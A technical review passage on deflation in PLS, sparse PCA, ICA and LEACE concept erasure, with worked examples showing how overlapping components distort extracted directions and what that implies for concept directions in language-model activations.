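*Model choice and squared prediction errors in PLS regression* (Ergon, Halstensen and Esbensen, 2011) advises against using ordinary NIPALS residuals to detect faults in a factory. Suppose a faulty sensor adds *a* to the first coordinate of the example. The score rises by *a*, but the NIPALS residual also changes by −*a*/2 in the second coordinate, which the fault did not affect. With Martens's version or Ergon's re-interpretation, only the score changes.

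### Data in several blocks

Chemists often have several blocks of data on each sample, for instance from different instruments. Multiblock PLS computes a score for each block and combines them into a shared score, called the super score. Westerhuis and Smilde (2001), in *Deflation in multiblock PLS*, compared three ways to deflate:

- Subtracting each block's own score from that block makes the predictions worse.
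- Subtracting the super score from every block gives the same predictions as ordinary PLS on all the variables together, but mixes information between blocks.
- Subtracting the super score's contribution from y avoids both problems.

The truth-and-style example shows all three effects if each coordinate is its own block. Subtracting a block's own score then removes everything in it, because the block has only one coordinate. After one round, the style signal that PLS needs to correct n + z is gone. Subtracting the super score n + z instead turns the second block from n into (n − z)/2, so a block that was unrelated to truth now contains it. Deflating y leaves both blocks unchanged, and the second block is still useful for cancelling style in the next round.

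Someone who treated the layers of a language model as blocks would face the same choice. If they subtracted a shared score from every layer, finding a concept in one layer afterward would no longer show that the layer originally represented it.

### Removing unwanted influences

Instead of extracting the target, one can subtract everything else. Orthogonal PLS (O-PLS), which Trygg and Wold introduced in 2002, removes components that vary strongly but have no correlation with y. One round on the example works like this:

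1. Compute the ordinary PLS weight (1, 0) and loading (1, ½).
2. Take the part of the loading orthogonal to the weight, and scale it to (0, 1).
3. Use this as a weight vector. The score is n, which has no correlation with truth.
4. Compute the loading of that score, (1, 1), and subtract n·(1, 1) from the data.

This removes style and keeps truth, leaving (z, 0). The score from step 3 is always uncorrelated with y, because the new weight vector is orthogonal to the ordinary one, which points along Xᵀy.

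However, ordinary PLS predicts just as well. *Further investigations on the relationship between the OPLS preprocessing and the NAS* (Boulet and Sabatier, 2020) reviews earlier work showing that each component O-PLS removes reduces the number of PLS components needed later by only one. Likewise, in the example, a single PLS component predicts z perfectly after one round of O-PLS, where ordinary PLS needed two. Supporters then argued that O-PLS makes models easier to interpret, but Boulet and Sabatier side with critics who doubt that too.

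Boulet and Sabatier also tested how much structure O-PLS leaves behind, using four sets of spectra that included apricots and grapes. As they removed more components, the remaining spectra became almost multiples of one another. After 5 to 40 removals, depending on the data set, a regression that weighted all wavelengths equally, or used just one wavelength, predicted as well as PLS. The single pattern that remains is not necessarily the target's pure spectrum, and they warn that it can contain features of other substances and lack some of the target's own.

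External parameter orthogonalization (EPO) uses a controlled experiment to find the unwanted influence. To measure sugar in fruit at any temperature, for example, a chemist records each fruit's spectrum at several temperatures and computes the differences. Sugar stays constant within each fruit, so the differences mainly reflect temperature. The chemist then runs PCA on the differences, projects the leading components out of all the spectra and fits PLS to what remains.

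For the truth-and-style example, the equivalent experiment would put the same statement in different styles. All the differences would lie along style's loading, (1, 1). Projecting out that direction leaves (z/2, −z/2), which contains no style and still determines truth exactly. But truth's pattern has changed from (1, 0) to (½, −½), which has half the squared length and includes the second coordinate, which truth did not affect before. EPO works well as preparation for a probe, but it distorts the target's pattern whenever the target and the unwanted influence overlap. O-PLS avoids this distortion in the example because its score measures style exactly, which is unlikely in real activations.

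### Testing each component

PLS keeps producing components until the data run out, so an analyst needs to know when to stop. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, test the components in the order NIPALS extracts them. They repeatedly split the samples into random halves, fit a single PLS component on one half and measure how well its predictions correlate with y on the other. If the average correlation is significant after allowing for the overlap between splits, they deflate the data and test the next component; otherwise they stop.

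Testing the components in a fixed order limits false positives. The procedure can keep a worthless component only if it wrongly accepts the first worthless one, so it doesn't need to correct for the number of tests, provided each test is valid. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki prove a guarantee for a simpler variant with a single split, where the deflation uses only the training half. With an error rate of 5 percent, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every component kept adds some signal beyond the earlier ones. They support the version with repeated splits only with simulations.

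A component can pass the test without representing anything new. Both PLS scores in the truth-and-style example correlate at 0.71 with z, so both would pass given enough data, although the data contain only one truth signal. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki found the same problem in simulations with a planted suppressor, a variable that improves prediction by cancelling unwanted variation, as style does here. They rotated two PLS components to make them easier to interpret. The second rotated axis matched the suppressor poorly, with a cosine between 0.04 and 0.29, yet the test detected a signal in 80 to 100 percent of runs.

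Large data sets also make very small improvements statistically significant. When word embeddings (vectors that represent words) were used to predict human ratings of pleasantness, components beyond the second raised the share of variance predicted on new data only from 0.601 to 0.625. The third and fourth components were still statistically significant, with p-values of about 10⁻²⁴ and 10⁻¹¹.

A significant set of components does not justify a claim about each axis within it. Rotating the axes leaves the joint prediction unchanged, but the rotated axes are not the components tested in sequence. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki tried a version of their test on a probe for word embeddings, but not on probes for the activations of deep networks.

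## What happens when components overlap

Deflation can create false patterns even when the data contain no noise. In *All sparse PCA models are wrong, but some are useful. Part II*, Camacho, Smilde and colleagues (2021) generated data from known sparse components and tested how well deflation recovered them. They trace the errors to two causes. If a component overlaps with another, subtracting it moves variance into the wrong coordinates. If a component lies outside the data's row space (the set of all weighted sums of the data points), subtracting it adds directions that weren't in the data.

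### Variance in the wrong coordinates

Suppose a researcher takes three measurements of each patient, (a, a + b, b), where b is the severity of a disease and a is other variation. a and b are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The measurements equal a·(1, 1, 0) + b·(0, 1, 1), so the two loading vectors overlap in the second measurement and have a cosine of 0.5. The researcher wants to know which measurements contain b, and the right answer is the second and third.

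Projection deflation gives a misleading answer even if the researcher starts with the exact loading of a:

1. Scaled to length 1, the vector (1, 1, 0) gives the score (2a + b)/√2. The overlap brings b into this score.
2. The score times the vector is (a + b/2, a + b/2, 0).
3. Subtracting this from the data leaves (−b/2, b/2, b).

The first measurement now tracks the disease, though it was unrelated before. (The published equation omits the minus sign.) As with EPO, prediction is no worse, but the pattern of b has changed from (0, 1, 1) to (−½, ½, 1). A sparse search limited to two measurements could no longer identify the right pair, because the first and third now capture exactly as much variance as the second and third. Westerhuis and Smilde had found the same kind of transfer between blocks in multiblock PLS.

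Schur complement deflation does no better here. It leaves (2b − a)/5 times (−1, 1, 2), which is the same wrong pattern, and the score still contains some of a.

The size of the error depends on the cosine ρ between the two loadings. Projecting out the first leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the second's squared length, and what remains has a cosine of √(1 − ρ²) with the original second loading. If the loadings are orthogonal, ρ is zero and the second loading doesn't change. Camacho and colleagues therefore consider deflation safe for orthogonal loadings, which include sparse loadings with no coordinates in common. Even then, deflation may not find the best set of components. *Sparse PCA via Bipartite Matchings* (2015) requires components to use separate coordinates but searches for them jointly, because extracting them one by one can be far from optimal even if each step is solved perfectly.

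*All Sparse PCA Models Are Wrong, But Some Are Useful. Part I* (Camacho, Smilde and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for computing all the scores together: T = XP(PᵀP)⁻¹, where X holds the data and the columns of P are the loadings. In the example, the formula separates a from b exactly, so subtracting a·(1, 1, 0) leaves b·(0, 1, 1) intact. But it needs every loading in advance, while deflation is supposed to find them one at a time. Computing scores separately can also count shared variance more than once. In one simulation, this made the explained and unexplained parts of a model add up to 255 percent of the total, and computing the scores together brought the sum back to 100 percent.

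### Directions the data never had

With enough noisy data points, the row space is the whole space. But 50 samples with 200 coordinates span at most 50 of the 200 dimensions. A sparse vector will then usually lie partly outside the row space, because weighted sums of noisy data points rarely contain many zeros. Lying partly outside can be an advantage, since the true component may be sparse, but it causes problems when the analyst subtracts the vector and searches again.

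The vector v is the sum of a part inside the row space of the data, v_in, and a part orthogonal to it, v_out. Every data point is orthogonal to v_out, so the score v·x depends only on v_in. But projection subtracts the score times all of v, so it also adds −(v·x)·v_out to every data point.

If every data point is a multiple of (2, 1), so that x = (2t, t), the data have a single component. A sparse method that allows one non-zero weight picks (1, 0), and projecting it out leaves (0, t). The next round then finds a second component, (0, 1), although the data had only one. The remainder (0, t) has 80 percent of its squared length outside the original row space.

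Schur complement deflation avoids this error because the loading it subtracts is always a weighted sum of data points. In the example, it removes everything and leaves no second component.

### Three compounds in five mixtures

Camacho and colleagues tested both problems together on simulated spectra. Three compounds absorb light at wavelengths 1–10, 6–15 and 11–20, and their spectra all rise and fall in the same way. Neighbouring spectra have a cosine similarity of 0.26. Five noiseless mixtures contain the compounds in different concentrations. In a control with two compounds whose spectra don't overlap, every method recovered both perfectly.

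Three of the six runs used the penalized matrix decomposition (PMD), which finds sparse loadings by limiting the sum of their absolute values. The comparison also included group-wise PCA, where each component may use only one group of correlated variables, and a method by Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani that estimates all components at once.

| Method | Artefact share, components 2 and 3 | Match with true loadings 1, 2 and 3 | Unexplained share of the data |
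|---|---|---|---|
| PMD, projection deflation | 20.4%, 77.5% | 0.975, 0.915, 0.478 | 0.020 |
| PMD, Mackey's generalized deflation | 17.2%, 68.1% | 0.980, 0.931, 0.602 | 0.015 |
| PMD, orthogonalized scores | – | 0.980, 0.925, 0.987 | 0.032 |
| Group-wise PCA, either deflation | 51.1%, 37.9% | 0.983, 0.818, 0.859 | 0.019 |
| Zou and colleagues, simultaneous | – | 0.979, 0.916, 0.953 | 0.042 |

The artefact share is the part of a component's variance that comes from directions absent from the original data. The match is the absolute cosine between the true and estimated loadings.

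With projection deflation, more than three quarters of the third component's variance was artefact, and its loading barely resembled the third compound. Mackey's deflation helped only a little. It guarantees that removed vectors stay removed, but its first subtraction is the same as ordinary projection, so it can also leave the row space.

Overlap alone explains little of this loss. If Mackey's deflation had removed the first two true loadings exactly, the remaining pattern would have matched the third compound at 0.96. But no method picked exactly the right ten wavelengths for the first compound, and the first loadings were 9 to 11 degrees outside the row space. The subtraction then turned these small errors into new directions. The version with orthogonalized scores started with loadings that were almost as inaccurate, yet it matched the third compound at 0.987.

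That version requires each new score to be orthogonal to the earlier ones. Camacho and colleagues class it as an alternative to deflation, but the requirement has the same effect as removing from every coordinate what the earlier scores predict. This makes it a form of Schur complement deflation and explains why it stays inside the row space. The requirement also distorts the scores, because the true concentrations were correlated, with cosines of up to 0.71. Its third score matched the true concentrations at 0.913, compared with 0.996 for group-wise PCA.

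An analyst who chose between these methods by explained variance would have picked the wrong one. The two that recovered the third loading best left the most data unexplained (0.032 and 0.042), while the two that recovered it worst left only 0.020 and 0.015.

### Random data and real mixtures

To check whether the result was specific to one example, Camacho and colleagues generated 100 random data sets, each with 50 samples, 200 variables and five components. Components had 32 non-zero weights on average, some shared with other components. They set each method to roughly the true level of sparsity, which an analyst of real data wouldn't know.

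Loadings from deflation moved further from the row space with each round, until they lay almost completely outside it. In some runs, artefacts made up all the variance of the fourth or fifth component. Loadings from the simultaneous method and the method with orthogonalized scores stayed close to the row space, and both methods recovered loadings and scores much more accurately.

The lack of noise makes this test harsher in one respect. Five noise-free components span only 5 of the 200 dimensions, so almost any error in a loading points outside the row space. With noise, the row space would have 50 dimensions, and more of the same error would fall inside it.

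The real data were nuclear magnetic resonance spectra of 23 mixtures of five chemicals, with 634 variables. Camacho and colleagues used PMD with projection deflation and used the known pure spectra to set the number of non-zero weights. Two of the five components roughly matched pure chemicals, a peptide and propanol. The other three bore little or no resemblance to any of the five chemicals. They tested no other method on these mixtures, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from deflation and how much from the sparse search.

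### Two diagnostics

In real applications nobody knows the true components, so Camacho and colleagues propose two checks that need only the data and the model. The first is the angle between a loading and the row space of the original data. The second is the artefact share, which takes the part of the loading that lies in the row space of the deflated data and measures how much of that part lies outside the original row space. In the example with x = (2t, t), the vector (1, 0) is at an angle of 27 degrees to the original row space, and the second component has an artefact share of 80 percent.

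They suggest that angles below 20 degrees and artefact shares below 20 percent seem reasonable, but call for more research on both thresholds. The angle is enough if a loading shares no variables with any other, or if it is orthogonal to the loadings it overlaps. For the rest, they advise trusting a component only if its artefact share is low.

In the three-compound simulation, a higher artefact share always went with a worse match across all the second and third components from deflation. The match fell from 0.931 at an artefact share of 17.2 percent to 0.478 at 77.5 percent. In the chemical mixtures, the two components that matched a pure chemical also had the lowest values on both diagnostics.

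But neither diagnostic detects variance transfer. In the patient example, the false pattern (−1, 1, 2) is a weighted sum of the two true loadings, so it lies inside the row space and its artefact share is zero. The only sign of the problem in this example is the cosine between the loadings.

In *All sparse PCA models are wrong, but some are useful. Part III*, Camacho, Smilde and colleagues (2025) conclude that orthogonalized scores or orthonormal loadings avoid large artefacts, but they say it is poorly understood how these constraints limit the solutions. They rate the simultaneous method of Zou and colleagues as the best in the series.

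### Overlap between concept directions

Camacho and colleagues worked with spectra and simulated data, so applying their results to activations is an inference from the algebra. But the conditions are similar, because concept directions overlap and researchers often estimate them from fewer examples than there are dimensions.

When features outnumber dimensions, as in superposition, some overlap is unavoidable, but it can be small. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the Welch bound, under which some pair among d directions in m dimensions must have an absolute cosine of at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). With 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is only 0.015.

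Related concepts can overlap far more than this. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that such overlap is meaningful, based on a small set of features with human ratings. Applying the 1 − ρ² rule to cosines from earlier in the report, including those that Scherbakov and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B, gives the expected damage from one projection:

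| Pair of loadings | Cosine | Squared length left | Cosine of new and old pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst pair at the Welch bound | 0.015 | 99.98% | 1.00 |
| Warmth and a typical other concept | 0.163 | 97% | 0.99 |
| Neighbouring spectra | 0.26 | 93% | 0.97 |
| Patient example | 0.5 | 75% | 0.87 |
| Warmth and empathy | 0.943 | 11% | 0.33 |

Projecting out warmth would barely change a typical concept, but it would remove most of empathy and turn the rest into a different pattern. A researcher who then looked for empathy might find a direction that still predicts it and wrongly conclude that this is how the model represents empathy. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) suggests that forcing the two directions to be orthogonal from the start may also distort concepts whose overlap reflects a real relation in meaning.

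Small overlaps can still add up when many concepts are active at once. Shi and colleagues explain that a linear score contains the intended feature plus cross-talk from every other active feature that overlaps with the weight vector. The joint formula from Part I removes the cross-talk completely only if the loadings are linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

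In the simplest case, two features, f₁ and f₂, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension, and the activation is f₁ − f₂. Projecting out the first feature's direction also removes the second. The best linear score explains only half the variance of either feature. If the two are rarely active together, however, a simple nonlinear rule can recover both almost perfectly by assigning positive activations to f₁ and negative ones to f₂. It is less certain whether trained language models depend heavily on such arrangements. Shi and colleagues caution that successful probing or steering can support a linear representation without establishing superposition.

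### Directions from another data set

Pham and colleagues extract a mean-difference direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. With one activation per prompt, the row space has at most 256 dimensions, while the models' activations have thousands. The row-space problem does not affect the mean difference itself, because the mean difference is a weighted sum of those activations.

An L2 penalty, which adds the squared length of the probe's weight vector to the training loss, also keeps that vector in the row space. Any part outside the row space would increase the penalty without changing any training score, so training removes it. This argument doesn't cover an L1 penalty, which favours sparse weights, and it can fail if the researcher rescales each coordinate before training and then converts the weights back to the original coordinates.

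A direction from another data set has no such protection. With 500 activations in 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has on average only 12 percent of its squared length in the row space, an angle of about 70 degrees. A real concept direction should lie closer to the row space than a random one, but it is not guaranteed to be within 20 degrees. Projecting it out would give each activation a component outside the original row space, proportional to its score on that direction, and a later search could mistake this component for a new concept.

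The closest precedent is *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (Chia, Wong and Pan, 2026), which steered models to imitate harmful chatbot behaviour in order to study it. Chia and colleagues worried that steering vectors make models incoherent when the vectors push activations outside their normal range, so they collected activations from 500 prompts, found the main directions of variation and kept only the part of each steering vector inside the subspace spanned by those directions. Camacho and colleagues mention the equivalent step for deflation, projecting a loading onto the row space before subtracting it, but did not test it.

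Both diagnostics are zero when there are more activations than dimensions, but the problem may remain. If the data points (2t, t) contain a little noise, their row space is the whole plane, so no vector can lie outside it, yet projecting out (1, 0) still leaves almost exactly (0, t). For large samples, the angle to a subspace that carries most of the variance, like Chia and colleagues', would therefore be more informative than the angle to the full row space.

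## Why the order of extraction matters

Overlap also makes the result of deflation depend on which component is removed first. In PCA the order makes no difference, but projecting out a vector that overlaps with an earlier one can bring back part of the earlier one.

### Two projections in two orders

In a small example from Mackey, the covariance matrix is the identity, (1 0; 0 1), so every direction has variance 1. The vectors to remove are u = (0.707, 0.707) and v = (1, 0), which meet at 45 degrees.

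1. Projecting out u leaves (½ −½; −½ ½), which has no variance along u.
2. Projecting out v leaves (0 0; 0 ½). The variance along v is now zero, but the variance along u is 0.707² × ½ = ¼.

So a quarter of the variance along u has returned. In the reverse order, the first step leaves (0 0; 0 1) and the second leaves (¼ −¼; −¼ ¼). The variance along u is now zero, but a quarter of the variance along v has returned.

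The same calculation works for any two unit vectors at an angle t. After the first projection, a data point y has no part along u. The second projection turns y into y − v(v·y), and the score of this new point along u is −cos t·(v·y). The variance that returns is therefore cos² t times whatever variance the data still had along v. If the original covariance matrix is the identity, that remaining variance is sin² t, so the amount that returns is

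cos² t · sin² t = ¼ sin² 2t.

This amount is zero when the vectors are parallel or orthogonal, the only cases in which the two projections commute (give the same result in either order). It is largest when the vectors are 45 degrees apart, as in Mackey's example. For real activations, which vary more in some directions than in others, the amount also depends on how much variance is left along v.

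What returns along a removed vector need not be the concept that was there before. In the truth-and-style example, x = z·(1, 0) + n·(1, 1), the two loadings also meet at 45 degrees. Projecting out both of them gives:

| Order | After the first projection | After the second | Concept still readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, then style | (0, n) | (−n/2, n/2) | Style |
| Style, then truth | (z/2, −z/2) | (0, −z/2) | Truth |

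In both orders, a probe can still perfectly decode the concept targeted second. The first projection changes that concept's pattern (style's goes from (1, 1) to (0, 1)), so the original loading no longer matches it. Removing several truth directions or style traits one after another, with vectors estimated beforehand, carries the same risk.

### Removing the joint span

The simplest remedy is to remove both vectors at once by subtracting each point's projection onto their span (all weighted sums of the two vectors). The result has no component along either vector. In two dimensions, this reduces every point to zero because the span is the whole plane.

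Orthogonalizing the vectors with Gram–Schmidt and then projecting them out one at a time has the same effect. The removed span no longer depends on the order, but the vector assigned to each concept still does. If truth comes first in the example, Gram–Schmidt gives (1, 0) for truth, which is its loading, and (0, 1) for style. If style comes first, it gives (0.707, 0.707) for style and (0.707, −0.707) for truth, which is truth's best probe.

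This guarantee also requires a fixed list of vectors. If the analyst searches for each new vector in the deflated data, an early choice can change which vectors they find later, and even the span can differ.

Another remedy is to repeat the two projections in turn. Within the plane of u and v, each projection after the first multiplies the remaining variance by cos² t. In Mackey's example, the total variance goes from 2 to 1, ½, ¼ and so on, so the result converges to joint removal. The speed depends on the angle:

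| Pair of vectors | Angle | Variance that returns along the first vector | Further projections until less than 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth and a typical other concept | 81° | 3% | 2 |
| Patient example | 60° | 19% | 4 |
| Mackey's example | 45° | 25% | 7 |
| Warmth and empathy | 19° | 10% | 40 |

The third column assumes equal variance in every direction, and the last column starts its count from the variance left in the plane after the first projection. Warmth and empathy restore less variance than Mackey's pair but require far more repetitions. Repeated projections still converge with several vectors, but Gram–Schmidt reaches the same result in a single pass. Repeating the projections mainly makes sense when a separate piece of software performs each one.

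### Cleaning brain scans in steps

Brain-imaging researchers have met this problem. Functional MRI (fMRI) records a signal over time at many points in the brain, and researchers clean it in several steps before analysis. One step subtracts the part that head movement linearly predicts, and another filters out unwanted frequencies. Both steps are projections. *Sliding windows analysis can undo the effects of preprocessing* (2024) describes earlier work by the same group showing that later steps can reintroduce signal that earlier steps removed.

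Suppose that head movement has a slow part and a fast part. After the first step, the brain signal is uncorrelated with head movement overall, but this may be because a positive contribution from the slow part cancels a negative one from the fast part. A filter that then removes slow frequencies also removes the positive contribution and leaves the negative one, so the cleaned signal correlates with head movement again. Based on the algebra, the same remedies as before should work, either fitting everything in one regression or filtering the head movement record too before subtracting what it predicts.

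Schur complement deflation also subtracts what a score predicts, but it computes each new score from the already deflated data. In Mackey's example it leaves nothing after two steps in either order. The brain-scan problem arises because the researcher fixes the second filter in advance. The same problem would arise for activations if someone subtracted what one label predicts and then what a second, correlated label predicts, without first adjusting the second label for the first.

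Cleaning can also fail when the analysis uses only part of the data. *Sliding windows analysis can undo the effects of preprocessing* is about studies that measure connections between brain regions over seconds or minutes instead of a whole scan. A correlation of zero over the whole scan can result from a positive correlation in one half and a negative one in the other. Similarly, activations uncorrelated with a concept across a data set may still correlate with it within a single topic. Projection deflation is safer in this one respect, because it sets the score along the removed vector to zero for every data point.

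### Credit for shared variance

Even if the removed span is the same in every order, each component's share of the variance is not. Mackey's count, which credits each new vector only with the variance it adds, divides the total of 3 between truth's and style's loadings like this:

| Order | Credit to truth | Credit to style |
|---|---|---|
| Truth first | 2 (67%) | 1 (33%) |
| Style first | 0.5 (17%) | 2.5 (83%) |

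Truth contributes a third of the variance, so both orders give it the wrong share. More data would not correct this, because the two patterns would overlap even if we measured them perfectly.

Regression has the same ambiguity. Type I, or sequential, sums of squares credit each predictor with the improvement it brings when added after the ones before it. Suppose we predict z from the two coordinates (n + z, n). If n is added first, it explains nothing, and n + z then gets 100 percent of the credit. If n + z is added first, each gets 50 percent. Crediting each predictor only with what it adds when it comes last removes the dependence on order, but here n + z gets 100 percent and n gets 50 percent, so the credits no longer add up to the total.

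Unlike in PCA, a component's position in the sequence doesn't reliably rank it by the variance it explains. In Mackey's pit-props test with the DCPCA search, the third component from Hotelling's deflation added 0.94 to the variance explained, out of a total of 13, while the fourth added 1.30 and the fifth 1.21. With Schur complement deflation, the fourth added 1.16 and the fifth 1.48.

### Precision depends on what came before

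Order can matter even when the true components don't overlap. The clearest evidence comes from independent component analysis (ICA), which separates mixed signals into statistically independent sources. Miettinen, Nordhausen and Taskinen (2018) apply it in *fICA* to recordings from eight sensors on a pregnant woman's stomach and chest. The first two components they extract come from the mother's heartbeat and the third from the foetus's.

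FastICA, a popular ICA algorithm, has a version that works by deflation:

1. Rescale the data so that every direction has variance 1. The vectors for independent sources are then orthogonal.
2. Find the unit vector whose score is as far as possible from a normal distribution, by some chosen measure. (Mixing independent sources tends to make the result look more normal.)
3. Find the next such vector among those orthogonal to all earlier ones, and repeat.

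With unlimited data and a suitable measure, every order would lead to the same vectors. But the first vector estimated from a finite sample will tilt slightly toward the other sources. The second must be orthogonal to the first, so it tilts too, even if its own source would be easy to find. Ollila (2010) concluded in *The Deflation-Based FastICA Estimator* that the accuracy of later components can depend mainly on the accuracy of earlier ones.

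The precision of each extracted vector affects only the vectors extracted after it. In the large-sample formulas of *An Overview of the Asymptotic Performance* (2015), a later vector's error in the direction of an earlier one depends on how precisely the algorithm estimated the earlier one. *Projection Pursuit for non-Gaussian Independent Components* (2016) finds that the precision of the first few vectors doesn't depend on the distributions of the sources extracted later.

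Miettinen and colleagues measured the effect with three simulated sources: one with a strongly skewed exponential distribution, one with a t-distribution that is close to normal, and one that is exactly normal. They ran 1,000 simulations with 5,000 data points each. The theoretical error, on a scale where 0 is perfect separation, was:

- 44.7 with the exponential source first and the normal one last
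- 67.7 with the t-distributed source first and the normal one last
- infinite in the large-sample limit if the normal source was not last

With three sources, an error in the first vector affects both later vectors, while an error in the second affects only the third, so it helps to start with the source that is easiest to estimate. The algorithm cannot find a normally distributed source by searching, but if that source is left until last, no search is needed because orthogonality to the other vectors already determines its direction.

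*Deflation-based FastICA reloaded* (Nordhausen, Ilmonen and colleagues, 2011) introduces a "reloaded" version of FastICA that chooses the extraction order deliberately. It roughly estimates all the sources with another method, calculates how precisely FastICA could recover each one, and then extracts them in the best order. Its average error was 46.7, close to that of the best possible order. Two standard software packages, which start the search at a random point, had average errors of 67.9 and 69.3.

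Symmetric FastICA avoids choosing an order by estimating all the vectors in parallel and adjusting them together to be orthogonal. This averages the errors instead of passing them from earlier vectors to later ones. Miettinen and colleagues say that researchers usually consider the symmetric version superior, but that deflation can do better when some sources are much easier to find than others.

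For concept directions, these results suggest starting with the concept measured most precisely. The vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues built from eight stories per side are imprecise, so they would be a poor place to start. But averaging also has a drawback when concepts really overlap. Making warmth and empathy orthogonal by the symmetric method would rotate each vector by 35 degrees, while Gram–Schmidt would leave one unchanged and rotate the other by 71 degrees.

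### Errors that accumulate

In FastICA, the tilt comes from limited data. Numerical error can build up too. In full, the bound that Liao and colleagues prove for Hotelling's deflation limits the distance between the computed and true kth eigenvector to

5 · Σᵢ (λᵢ/λₖ) · δᵢ · Πⱼ (3 + 2λⱼ/gⱼ),

where the sum runs over rounds i = 1 to k and the product over rounds j = i + 1 to k. Here δᵢ is the new error in round i, λᵢ is the ith eigenvalue, and gⱼ is the distance from the jth eigenvalue to the next. The bound holds only if the errors are small compared with these distances.

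The ratio λᵢ/λₖ gives extra weight to errors in strong components. With eigenvalues 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and ⅕, an error in the first round is multiplied by 9 × 11 × 13 × 15 = 19,305 by the fifth component. Including the ratio, which is 5 here, and the leading 5, the bound allows the error to grow about 480,000 times. To guarantee an error below 0.01 in the fifth component, the first would need an error below about 2 × 10⁻⁸, even if every later round were exact.

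For power iteration, Liao and colleagues replace each factor with 8 and add a term that shrinks as the algorithm runs longer. The product falls to 4,096 for the fifth component and from about 75 billion to 134 million for the tenth.

Actual errors can be much more local than these bounds suggest. Liao and colleagues ran power iteration for 200 steps per component on a simulated matrix with 100 coordinates and the same eigenvalues. The computed vectors overlapped noticeably only with true eigenvectors of similar rank. An analyst can also reduce numerical error by running the algorithm longer, which is easier than getting the extra data needed to make a FastICA vector more precise.

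### Greedy and joint sparse PCA

Deflation is greedy, meaning that it extracts the best component available at each step and never changes it afterward. Cory-Wright and Pauphilet developed a method for sparse PCA in which earlier components can still change in response to later ones. It updates each component in turn while holding the others fixed, with a penalty for overlap, and then goes through them all again with a higher penalty.

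They compared it with other methods on simulated data with 50 coordinates and two hidden components, each with 20 non-zero weights. The components shared 5, 50 or 95 percent of these coordinates. The scores below measure how well each method identified the right coordinates, averaged over 20 data sets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Method | 5% shared | 50% shared | 95% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
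| Cory-Wright and Pauphilet, revisiting | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Exact sparse search with projection deflation | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Hein and Bühler, deflation | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Zou and colleagues, simultaneous | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Revisiting helped most when the components shared few coordinates. When they shared 95 percent, every method was close to chance. The hidden components then had a cosine of 0.95, so pushing them toward orthogonality moved the estimates away from the correct answer. There was also little signal left to find after the first component, because the signal's variance along the sum of the two components was 39 times as large as along their difference. When each method had to pick exactly 20 coordinates per component, the revisiting method still picked slightly more of the correct ones than the exact search with deflation (51 percent versus 48 percent).

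Estimating all the components at once does not by itself ensure good results. In Cory-Wright and Pauphilet's comparison, the simultaneous method of Zou and colleagues came last at every level of overlap, although Camacho and colleagues had rated it the best in their series. Camacho and colleagues used noise-free simulations and set each method to roughly the true sparsity, while Cory-Wright and Pauphilet added noise and ran this method with the default settings of a standard package. These differences may explain why the rankings disagree, but neither study isolates their effects.

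On seven real data sets, deflation with the exact search explained an average of 26.6 percent of the variance, compared with 24.9 percent for the revisiting method, and took 41 seconds instead of 26 minutes. But its components were further from orthogonal, so some of the difference may come from counting shared variance twice. Deflation did best when the components had very few non-zero weights and hardly overlapped, which is also when order matters least.

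On the pit-props data, a good greedy method can match a joint one on explained variance. Cory-Wright and Pauphilet's joint method explained 81 percent with six nearly orthogonal components of four non-zero weights each, and they report that earlier methods had explained less than 70 percent with about twice as many weights. But Mackey's generalized deflation, a greedy method, had already reached 82.2 percent with the same number of components and weights, without requiring the components to be orthogonal. The joint method's advantage on this benchmark is that its components overlap less, so each one's share of the variance depends less on order.

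## Removing one concept in a single step

The order of extraction does not matter when there is only one concept to remove. Concept erasure is then deflation with a label. One subtracts a component from every activation and checks whether a probe can still predict the label from what remains. LEACE does this with the smallest possible edit. For a yes/no concept, it is the same as Schur complement deflation applied to the best probe.

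### When a concept counts as removed

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines success as linear guardedness, which means that no linear probe can predict the label from the activations with a lower average loss than a constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, such as squared error or the cross-entropy of logistic regression.

They prove that linear guardedness is equivalent to each of these conditions:

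- All classes have the same average activation.
- Every coordinate has zero covariance with the label.
- Every linear classifier has the same average output in each class.

For a yes/no label, the first two conditions are the same, because the covariances with the label are proportional to the difference between the two class means, as in the first round of PLS.

If every class has the same average activation, no linear probe can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. A linear probe's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average activation, so its average output is the same value c in every class. By Jensen's inequality, always outputting c does at least as well on average as giving outputs that vary around c. If the class averages differ, a probe with a small weight along the difference has a lower cross-entropy than any constant guess.

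Guardedness limits a probe's loss but not its accuracy. Suppose true statements score 1 on some coordinate 90 percent of the time and −9 otherwise, while false statements score −1 and 9 in the same proportions. Both classes average 0, so a linear probe trained on this coordinate gives a constant output. But someone who guesses "true" for every positive score and "false" for every negative one is right 90 percent of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about ranking examples by a score. It adds that LEACE's guarantee holds on the data used to compute its averages and covariances, but not necessarily on new data.

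### Which subtractions remove it

Projection and Schur complement deflation both replace a centred activation x with x − b(a·x). Here a is the weight vector that gives the score, and b is the pattern that one subtracts. This changes the mean difference from Δ to

Δ − b(a·Δ).

The edit erases the concept linearly only if this is zero, which requires b to be parallel to Δ. The scale must also be right (a·b = 1), which both projection and Schur complement deflation ensure. Belrose and colleagues prove that a linear edit of any rank erases a concept linearly exactly when the edited activations have zero covariance with the label.

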